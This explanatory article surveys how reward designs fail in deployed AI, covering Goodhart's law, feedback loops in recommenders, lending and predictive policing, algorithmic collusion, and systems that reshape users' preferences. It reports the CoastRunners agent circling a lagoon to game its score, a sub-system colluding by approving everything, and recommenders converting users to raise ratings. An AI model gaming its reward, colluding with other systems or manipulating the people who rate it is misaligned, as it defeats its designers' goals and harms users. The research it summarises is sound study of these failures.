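# How feedback loops and colluding sub-systems defeat simple reward designs in deployed AI

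## Rewards, proxies and the feedback a designer leaves out

In artificial intelligence, a reward is the number that a designer builds or trains a system to maximize. A video service may reward its recommendation software for minutes watched, and a shop may reward its pricing software for profit. Reward design means choosing that number. It usually rests on the unstated assumption that the people, firms and other software around the system will keep behaving as they did when the designer chose the reward.

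Deployment often breaks this assumption. In a feedback loop, the system's output changes its surroundings, and those changes then affect its later input or reward. Systems that should compete with or check one another can also settle into behaviour that raises all their rewards but defeats the purpose of having several systems.

### A video app that learns from watch time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by acting. The software, or agent, observes its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates these parts with a hypothetical video app. A video starts when the user opens the app. She can swipe to skip it, and if she watches to the end,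 the next one plays automatically. The agent's action is the choice of the next video, its observations are the record of what she has watched and skipped, and its policy turns that record into a choice.

A programmer could write the policy by hand, for instance as a rule that plays recent videos on the topic the user most often watches to the end. But the user may tire of that topic, and the rule would never reveal what else she likes. With reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies only a reward, and total watch time is the natural choice. The agent then tries videos, records how long the user watches, and shifts its policy towards whatever increases watch time. It also occasionally tries an unfamiliar topic as an experiment.

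In symbols, the agent looks for the policy that maximizes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to some planning horizon, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a minute of viewing time ten videos from now counts about a third as much as a minute now.

Watch time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the app designer's real goal. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, report that Google treated hours spent on YouTube as a sign of how happy viewers were with what they found. A proxy can be inaccurate even before anyone optimises it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model meant to predict strokes from medical records, in which a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors. The records contained billing codes rather than direct measurements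 of strokes, so the model had largely identified people who see doctors often.

### One agent, one fixed game

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and much-cited failure that involved no outside feedback. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of the race.

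The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The flaw was in the scoring from the start. The lagoon was there before training began, and the game's rules did not change when an agent learned to exploit them. A designer who noticed the loop could have rewarded progress around the course instead, and the targets would have stayed where they were. OpenAI proposed similar remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or letting people rate its runs. The video app is harder to fix because the people who supply its videos can respond to a new reward as readily as to the old one.

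### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975 from experience with monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had until then moved in step with it. In most cases, the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. The popular wording, which Thomas and Uminsky credit to Strathern (1997), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

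Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. In terms of the app:

- Regressional: picking the videos with the highest watch time also picks those whose figure happens to overstate their worth.
- Extremal: watch time tracks enjoyment over an ordinary evening and stops tracking it at nine hours a day, a range the designer never observed.
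- Causal: the designer's own intervention cuts the link, as when autoplay adds minutes that no one chose to watch.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals works on the measure, as when an uploader pads a five-minute video to twelve.

How much harm a proxy causes depends on its error. The measure can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a video that scores ten points above average on M has an expected G five points above average. M overstates the video's value, but choosing by M is still better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this mild result depends on the bell curve. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. M and G then become negatively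 correlated among the top scorers, and optimizing harder for M makes the outcome worse. Designers seldom know in advance which kind of error a proxy has.

The boat race fits the extremal variant best. Score and progress rise together when a boat sails the course, but the agent found a way to raise its score without progressing along it. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, even when the environment does not change. The causal and adversarial variants require a response, either from the system in which the designer has intervened or from another party.

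### Control, behaviour and exogenous feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three ways a learning system's actions feed back into it. The simplest is control feedback. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and reads the temperature again, following the same rule throughout. In the video app, when a user swipes away a cooking video after four seconds, the policy uses the swipe as input and selects a music video next.

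Behaviour feedback changes the rule a system follows. A smart thermostat might learn from past readings to start the furnace earlier in winter. The app's agent finds, over many sessions, that people who finish one kind of video tend to stay for another, and updates its policy. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the evidence for each update comes from sessions that earlier versions of the policy shaped. The app's data about its users therefore depends on what it has already shown them.

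Both kinds belong to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, but exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, does not. It occurs when the surrounding domain shifts in response to the deployed system, through channels outside the designer's model. People who make videos for a living notice what the app promotes and make more of it, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that on YouTube this could push creators towards outrage and conspiracy. Lambert and colleagues describe a news recommender that optimises for clicks, to which editors respond with clickbait headlines. In both cases, the designer treated the stock of items as a fixed part of the environment, but the policy's success changed it.

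Thomas and Uminsky cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who worked on YouTube, for the claim that rewarding watch time encouraged conspiracy videos, since a viewer who believes that all other media lie will keep watching. His account describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure how much of the change in YouTube's content came from the reward.

Statisticians use the term distribution shift when data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Exo-feedback is a narrower term for shift that the deployed system helps cause. It can also arise without reinforcement learning, such as when a company trains an ordinary predictive model, acts on the predictions and retrains on fresh data.

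### Why the reward has no term for it

A reward function, r(s, a), takes the state of the environment and the agent's action and returns a number. The state contains only what the designer decided to represent. For the app, this might be the user's viewing history, the time of day and the list of available videos. It does not include a creator's decision to drop careful documentaries for angry monologues. Lambert and colleagues point out that a reward written from the agent's side will not include harm to outside parties, so nothing discourages the agent from causing it.

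The designer also assumes a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. This function has the same gap as the reward. Learning a good policy from past experience requires these probabilities to stay fairly stable, but they change when creators adapt. The same recommendation to the same viewer now leads to a different state, because different videos are available to recommend afterwards.

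The loop may even look like success. Suppose angry monologues hold viewers two minutes longer than documentaries did. As creators switch to monologues, watch time and the agent's reward rise together, and the designer's dashboard shows an improvement. The designer would see the loss only by measuring something the reward leaves out, such as whether viewers are glad a month later that they watched.

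If creators respond to the policy, the designer can include them in the state and lengthen the planning horizon to cover their responses. Gilbert and colleagues cite a simulation by Ruohan Zhan and others (2021) of a recommender that takes creators' satisfaction into account as well as viewers'. In principle, this approach would turn any outside response that the agent could predict into ordinary control or behaviour feedback. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, a proposal for documenting deployed systems, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) doubt that designers can fully achieve this, because the observations would have to be rich enough and the horizon long enough to cover everything that matters. They conclude that exo-feedback is "fundamentally unavoidable in practice".

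This argument about modelling can't be used to predict how large the effect will be in any given case. A thermostat has exo-feedback too, since people in a warmer house change how they dress, but hardly anyone needs to worry about it. The argument does establish that a wider model still has a boundary, so one that includes creators, for example, still leaves out advertisers and legislators.

A cross-domain feedback loop passes through a domain the designer did not model, such as politics or a rival's pricing, before it returns to the system. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, by Gilbert and colleagues, cites a *New York Times* investigation that found YouTube's recommendations had upended parts of daily life in Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018. By that year, recommendations accounted for over 70 percent of views on the site. If recommendations do affect politics,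 politics can affect them in turn, through what people upload and search for and through the laws that govern the platform. The evidence in this example is journalistic and covers only the effect of recommendations on politics. The paper also leaves open whether to blame a platform's choice of metric or the mere presence of conspiracy videos.

### Sub-systems and two meanings of collusion

Most deployed products contain more than one optimiser. The video app might have one model that recommends videos, another that sets advertising prices and a third that checks the quality of recommendations. Each is a sub-system, meaning one of several components or agents that together produce the outcome the designer cares about. Independent systems in a shared market, such as the pricing software of two rival shops, are also sub-systems.

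*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways such groups fail by the agents' goals and the designer's intentions. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation in a setting, such as a market, where nobody outside the group wants it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) uses the word just as broadly, for AI agents that cooperate "in an undesired manner". By this broad definition, the app's quality checker colludes with its recommender if it approves everything because approvals raise the reward of both.

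*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion, in the loose sense, in teams of agents that are supposed to work together. It compares the team's score on the designer's own objective in normal operation with the score when a coalition of two or more members makes its choices. The coalition is "Δ-collusive" if the score drops by at least a chosen amount Δ. A merely incompetent coalition could also meet this threshold, but the paper's verbal definition excludes it by requiring the members to coordinate in steering the system away from its objective.

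Economists define collusion more strictly. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) says that firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive price (one above what competing sellers would otherwise set) and punish it for departing from that price. In his simplest example, a seller charges the high price as long as everyone has always done so, and drops to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. The collusion is tacit if the sellers arrive at such strategies without agreement or communication.

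The threat of punishment can make it worthwhile for sellers to hold a high price. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a week at the high price and 6 at the competitive one, and a seller who undercuts earns 16 for one week before the other retaliates for good. If a seller values a given profit at δ times the same profit a week earlier, holding the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good whenever δ is 0.6 or more, so patient sellers keep the high price out of self-interest. Without retaliation, undercutting pays at any δ.

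High prices alone do not meet this standard. Harrington observes that firms might lobby a government for a price floor, which would raise prices without any collusive scheme among them. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two short-sighted firms that choose their pricing algorithms independently. The firms have no channel for explicit or implicit collusion, yet prices still climb repeatedly to collusive levels. Abada and colleagues, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), take the opposing view that high prices hurt consumers whatever strategy lies behind them. That paper therefore uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome.

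The choice of meaning changes what a researcher reports. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing sellers whose prices were set by learning algorithms. In 36 percent of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable, as the strict meaning requires. Where no such punishment supported high prices, a seller could gain by cutting its price, but typically only by hundredths of a percent. Buyers would hardly notice the difference between the two groups. The difference matters more for whether the prices last, since a seller that could gain from a price cut may eventually discover it. The loose meaning is enough to judge whether a market or a system of checks has failed its purpose.

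### Failure without malice

Colluding systems gain at someone else's expense, but separately built systems can also harm themselves. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances acts against its own interests because of what one or more other agents do. This happens when the agent's objective no longer matches its goal, or when the relationship it learned between actions, measure and goal no longer holds. The other agents may be malicious, but the definition does not require it.

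Two rival video apps might each learn that a notification brings a user back for a few minutes, and so send more of them. Users tolerate ten a day from one app, but when both send ten, users mute them all, and both apps lose viewers they would have kept if either had sent fewer. Manheim's threshold model describes the general pattern, in which each agent pushes on its own variable, unaware that the total is nearing a level beyond which all of them lose. Neither company intends to harm the other, and a trial of either app on users who didn't have the other would have found nothing wrong.

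## When a system's decisions produce the data it learns from

An organisation that acts on a model's predictions and then retrains the model on the results is training it partly on the effects of its own decisions. Those decisions can change the outcomes themselves, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. They can also change which outcomes are recorded, as when a police department patrols one neighbourhood heavily and so records more of the crime that happens there.

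### A forecast that raises the default rate

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. The lender's prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic forecast can be self-negating, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review of the field traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that at least one possible forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps.

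Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write the distribution as D(θ), where θ is the set of numbers that define the deployed model. Retraining means collecting data from D(θ) and choosing the model with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit those data. But deploying the new model changes the distribution again.

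Suppose a lender forecasts that t percent of its borrowers will default and sets interest rates to match, which makes the actual default rate 10 + 0.5t percent. It starts with a forecast of 0 and sees 10 percent default. It retrains to forecast 10, raises its rates, and sees 15. The next forecasts are 15 and 17.5, and the series approaches 20, where the forecast matches the outcome because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If borrowers respond more strongly, with 1.1 in place of 0.5, the forecasts run 10, 21, 33.1 and keep climbing until the formula gives impossible default rates above 100 percent.

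Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which retraining settles. It involves three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance is the average amount by which the data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the slope of the loss changes when the parameters move by one unit. A high value means that the loss has a sharply defined minimum.
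- Smoothness, β, limits how much that slope changes when the parameters or the data move by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For a loss of half the squared error, ½(y − t)², where y is the default rate, the slope with respect to t is t − y, so γ, β and the threshold γ/β all equal 1. The lender's sensitivity of 0.5 is below the threshold, so each round halves the distance to 20. The sensitivity of 1.1 is above it. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

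### Stable, accurate and still not best

A model is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is the lowest that any model can achieve on its own data. The lender's forecast of 20 is stable, and it is also optimal if the lender cares only about accuracy.

Now suppose that each percentage point of default also costs the lender 2, so that the full loss is ½(y − t)² + 2y.

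| Forecast | Default rate | Loss from forecast error | Cost of defaults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| 16 | 18 | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The best forecast is 16 percent. It is two points below the resulting default rate, but it leads to lower interest rates and fewer defaults. Retraining will not lead to this forecast, because each round treats the observed default rate as fixed, which makes the cost 2y the same for every forecast. A lender that started at 16 would see an 18 percent default rate, retrain to 18, then to 19, and gradually return to 20.

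Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. Learning fits the model to current data, while steering moves the data to a distribution on which the loss is lower. In the example, moving the forecast from 20 to 16 first adds 8 to the loss, because the forecast no longer matches the default rate of 20. The fall in defaults then subtracts 10. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under such a model give no reason to change it.

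A system told to account for its own effects will steer outcomes toward whatever lowers its loss. If each point of default earned the lender 2 in fees, the best forecast would be 24, and 22 percent of borrowers would default. The designer of such a system therefore needs to be more careful about the objective.

Stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. At a sensitivity of 0.1, the lender's stable forecast would be 11.1 and its best forecast 10.9, a difference few lenders would bother to correct.

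Accuracy, when measured only by calibration, can be a weak guide if predictions influence outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can find calibrated predictions however they influence outcomes, but that these predictions can have the highest loss of any available. Suppose each pupil's chance of graduating becomes whatever her school tells her it is. A school that tells every pupil "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast doesn't distinguish between pupils and has the largest possible expected squared error, while a forecast of 100 percent would always come true.

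### When acting on a warning removes the evidence for it

Some feedback loops never settle on a stable forecast. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to any patient whose forecast risk of readmission is 30 percent or more. One group's risk is 40 percent without the care and 15 percent with it. The first model forecasts 40 percent, so the patients get the care and 15 percent return. A model retrained on those records forecasts 15 percent, so the care stops and 40 percent return. The forecasts alternate between 40 and 15 percent as long as the hospital keeps retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which no stable model exists because the outcome jumps at a threshold.

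*Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on tests for this kind of effect, cites research showing that naive updating can make such models worse and calls the problem particularly relevant to health care. One remedy is to forecast what would happen without the intervention, so that the hospital would keep forecasting 40 percent and keep providing the care. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this idea for organ transplants, where doctors could set priority partly by who would die soonest without one. Such forecasts are hard to support with evidence, because once every high-risk patient receives care, new records no longer show directly what happens without it.

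*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model at all from the effect of replacing one version with the next. The original theory compares deployed models only with one another, so it misses the first effect. If a hospital's forecasts had stopped changing, retraining would have almost no effect, even if deploying the model had greatly changed patients' outcomes.

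### Measurements from deployed systems

Researchers have proved much more about performative prediction than they have measured in the field. One of the clearer figures comes from search advertising. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of advertisements in the top two positions on a results page to gauge how far a search firm can steer its users. Showing an advertisement in the top position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21 percent increase over the second position's average of about 0.023. The firm's ranking therefore changes the click data it could learn from. However, the figure covers a single choice of position and does not show what happens after many rounds of retraining.

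Much of the newer work develops tools for handling this feedback. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for models whose predictions affect their targets, and demonstrate the method in numerical experiments. They believe they are the first to derive such intervals. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) bounds a model's future error using the share of people in a sample who changed their behaviour because of its predictions, such as drivers who took another route. A navigation company could observe that share directly, but an employment office that sends high-risk jobseekers to training would have more trouble, because it must work out who would have found a job anyway.

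### Patrols that decide which crimes enter the record

The lender's records are accurate, but the records used in predictive policing depend on where the police went. PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and other US departments have used, treats crime somewhat like earthquakes. Each recorded incident raises the predicted rate for its area, and the increase fades with time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers can find only where they patrol, from reported incidents, which residents phone in.

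Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for incidents recorded in area A and black balls for incidents recorded in area B. Each day runs as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the area with that colour.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
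4. If the officer finds one, the department adds another ball of that colour.

The share of red balls represents the department's current estimate of A's share of crime. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match the true shares, so an area with 40 percent of the crime should get 40 percent of the patrols.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls for area A and 40 black balls for the other area. The officer visits A on about 60 percent of days and makes about 60 percent of the discoveries there. The new records match the old split, so nothing corrects the estimate towards the true value of one half. A's share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues use past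 incident counts of 609 and 379 for the two busiest areas of Oakland, California. If the urn starts with those numbers, the final share will almost certainly be close to 62 percent, even if the two areas have identical crime rates.

Small differences in crime can lead to much larger differences in patrols. If A has a crime rate of 10 percent and B of 11 percent, patrols should split about 48 to 52. Starting from an evenly filled urn, new balls arrive in that ratio at first. But this raises B's share of the urn above half, so the officer visits B more often and the next balls favour B a little more. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100 percent.

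The proof does not establish how long this takes. In this model, A's count grows roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, it would take on the order of a trillion recorded crimes for A's share to fall to a tenth. No police department will reach that limit, so the drift matters in practice only if crime rates differ by more than they do here or if old records expire.

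Ensign and colleagues simulated such conditions with estimates of daily drug use in Oakland, using 3.69 incidents for the busiest area and 2.82 for the next. Each ball also had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busiest area alone, although it had only 56.7 percent of the two areas' incidents. The researchers report similar results when no balls disappeared.

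Calls from residents weaken the loop because they come in no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the formula of Ensign and colleagues puts the busiest area's long-run share at about 60 percent, much nearer to 56.7. That result assumes residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others. The models in that simulation predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom report crimes, regardless of the true crime rate.

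### Giving discovered incidents less weight

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding a share of the incidents officers discover in each area, equal to the share of days they patrol it. If officers go to A on 90 percent of days and to B on 10 percent, the department discards 90 percent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. When the crime rates are equal, the same number of records remains from each area, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The department could instead keep every incident and divide its weight by the probability of a patrol in that area, as survey statisticians do when some households are more likely than others to enter a sample. Residents' reports don't need this correction.

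Because the correction changes only the inputs, a department could apply it without access to the software's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it in 300 simulated year-long runs of a PredPol implementation that learned from the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the correction, the predicted shares varied widely between runs and did not converge on the true shares, but with it they fluctuated noisily around them.

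The method also works only if every area has a real chance of being patrolled. If a department sends officers only to its highest-ranked locations, the others produce no discovered incidents, and weighting cannot replace the missing data. Nor can it correct for officers who overlook an offence in one area but record the same kind of offence in another. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries follow true crime rates, and warn that the correction may fail when this is false.

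### What a field trial could detect

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, tested for racial bias with data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether they got boxes chosen by an algorithm or by a human analyst, and they did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and the algorithm learned from crimes the public had reported.

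The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Police made many more arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, with 61 compared with 33 in one division, 57 compared with 34 in another and 208 compared with 102 in the third. But the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the other. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

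This is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests on the same day. The evidence is weaker for arrests inside the boxes, because no division recorded more than 15 arrests of white people there under either condition. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70 percent of box arrests on analyst days and 76 percent on algorithm days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brantingham and colleagues also note that they lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and that their method cannot show whether arrests were biased under both kinds of map.

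The trial was not designed to detect a runaway loop. The maps alternated within the same divisions, so any lasting effect of one day's patrols would affect later days of both kinds. Semsar and colleagues point out that the analysis did not examine where police became concentrated after long use. The algorithm also learned from reported crimes, which largely prevents patrols from generating new training data, the мechanism behind the runaway loop in the urn model. The trial therefore doesn't contradict that model. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a system learns from arrests or from offences that police have discretion over.

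Patrols can also produce the opposite kind of feedback by deterring crime. In the same trial, first reported in Mohler, Short and colleagues' *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), crime fell by 7.4 percent on algorithm days and 3.5 percent on analyst days at average patrol time, though the estimates were too imprecise to tell the two apart. If patrols prevent the burglaries a model forecast, the forecast will look wrong afterwards, and a model trained on reports may move patrols away from a place because they deterred crime there. The effect may be negligible elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime.

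The evidence on effects over many months still comes mostly from simulations. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with ordinary hot spots policing, in which a department sends officers to places with many past crimes. Feedback led to biased patrols under both methods. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but their bias grew faster. In some versions, it led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, contrary to what Kristian Lum and William Isaac had found in a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland. The loop reinforces whatever pattern the local records contain, so results from one city don't necessarily apply to another. Dropping the software doesn't remove the loop if the department still uses its own records to choose where to patrol.

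### Arrest records outside the police department

Systems that do not plan patrols can also use arrest data. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Chicago police program that made predictions about individuals. One of the few factors the police disclosed was whether a person had ever been arrested on weapons charges. Heavier patrols in one neighbourhood could therefore raise its residents' scores by producing more arrests, even if people elsewhere carried weapons just as often.

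The problem is more serious when the label, the outcome a model learns to predict, is arrest. Suppose a court wants to know who will commit another crime after release, but its records show only who was arrested again. Two men each commit one offence a year. Police detect 20 percent of offences in one man's neighbourhood and 5 percent in the other's. A model trained on these records will rate the first man as four times the risk. Later arrests will match that rating, even though the two men offend equally often. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes the same criticism of crime mapping, that arrest is a poor proxy for offending.

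If the first man's score brings closer supervision, officers will detect more of what he does, and his record will lengthen. Patrols now affect arrest records, which affect the court's decisions, which in turn affect policing. If the court detains him instead, it never learns whether he would have offended if released. Ensign and colleagues note the same gap in lending and hiring, where a company sees results only for the people it accepts.

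The correction for patrols is hard to apply here because it requires the probability that police were present to make each arrest. A department could estimate that probability from its patrol logs, but a court that receives only a list of arrests cannot. The designer of the court's system may not know that a patrol algorithm helped produce the list.

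## When a system influences the people who reward it

Police patrols and lending decisions change the records that a system learns from. If the reward comes from people's clicks, ratings or purchases, a system can also change the people. A video app can raise watch time by finding videos that a viewer already enjoys, or by gradually giving her a taste for the kind that keeps people watching longest. A chatbot can earn a high rating by giving a good answer, or by convincing the user that a bad answer is good. The designer would see only longer watch time and better ratings, which don't show whether the system changed the viewer's preferences or the user's judgement.

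### Better predictions or more predictable readers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in news recommendation systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own inputs.

Suppose a news app has 100 readers, and its score is the percentage of their clicks that it predicts correctly. Fifty of them care mostly about sport, and the app predicts 90 percent of their clicks. The other fifty have varied tastes, and the app predicts 60 percent of theirs, so its score is 75. A better model that predicts 70 percent of the varied readers' clicks would raise the score to 80. If the app instead shows so much sport that forty of the varied readers leave, the score rises to 85 with no improvement in the model.

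Krueger and colleagues do not consider all such shifts harmful. A driver who brakes at a collision warning prevents the predicted crash, which is the purpose of the warning. A designer who asks a news app for accurate predictions has its existing readers in mind, but the score is not limited to those readers.

### How a training method can expose the incentive

Whether a system exploits such an opportunity depends partly on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a recommender could raise next month's score by driving some readers away now, but if it learns only from each reader's immediate response, its training does not reward it for doing so.

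A version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move tests how easily this protection fails. Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The agent's discount factor is zero, so it should ignore the next round and always defect. If it cooperates, training has led it to give up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances, much as a recommender might do to make its readers more predictable.

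With ordinary training, the agents almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the procedure periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate under this procedure, although the reward and the discount factor stayed the same. An agent that kept cooperating scored 0 per round and one that kept defecting scored −½, so the procedure tended to copy the cooperators.

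Q-learning, a standard method, also failed the test in three of five runs, without any copying between agents. In those runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, its cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

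In a simulated news service, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60 percent, these recommenders caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones. The simulation assumed that readers become more interested in whatever topic they see, so it doesn't measure how strongly real readers respond. But it shows that an engineer can alter a recommender's effect on its users just by changing the training procedure.

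### Which preferences should count

A designer who knows that a system will change people's preferences still has to decide which preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual fixed reward with a family of rewards, R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the reward for an action can depend on which θ the designer uses to judge it.

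In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. He rates the first video −100 but, once converted, rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after one video, 0 after two and +100 after three. With three or more videos, converting Bob therefore gives the system a higher total than leaving him alone. The original Bob would have objected to the whole plan, even though the converted Bob wants it to continue.

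Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. The table shows five of them.

| Preferences that judge each action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at the time | The system converts Bob because he will rate later videos highly |
| Those the person had at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system tries to keep him one |
| Those the person has at the end | Bob's early objections count for nothing, so converting him pays even with a single video |
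| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| An ideal set | Someone must decide which preferences are ideal |

A system that counts only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that counted only his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would by then rate each step at −10.

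Changing the planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that planned only two videos ahead would have no reason to convert Bob. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a good immediate response but loses the reader's trust later. A longer horizon would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases where a person's preferences can change only once, a sufficiently long horizon always makes the change worthwhile if the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could.

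The paper concludes that all eight objectives either encourage influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. In many of its examples, the cautious objectives leave the system with nothing to do. A ban on all influence would also rule out useful systems, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly to change.

### Language models trained on users' approval

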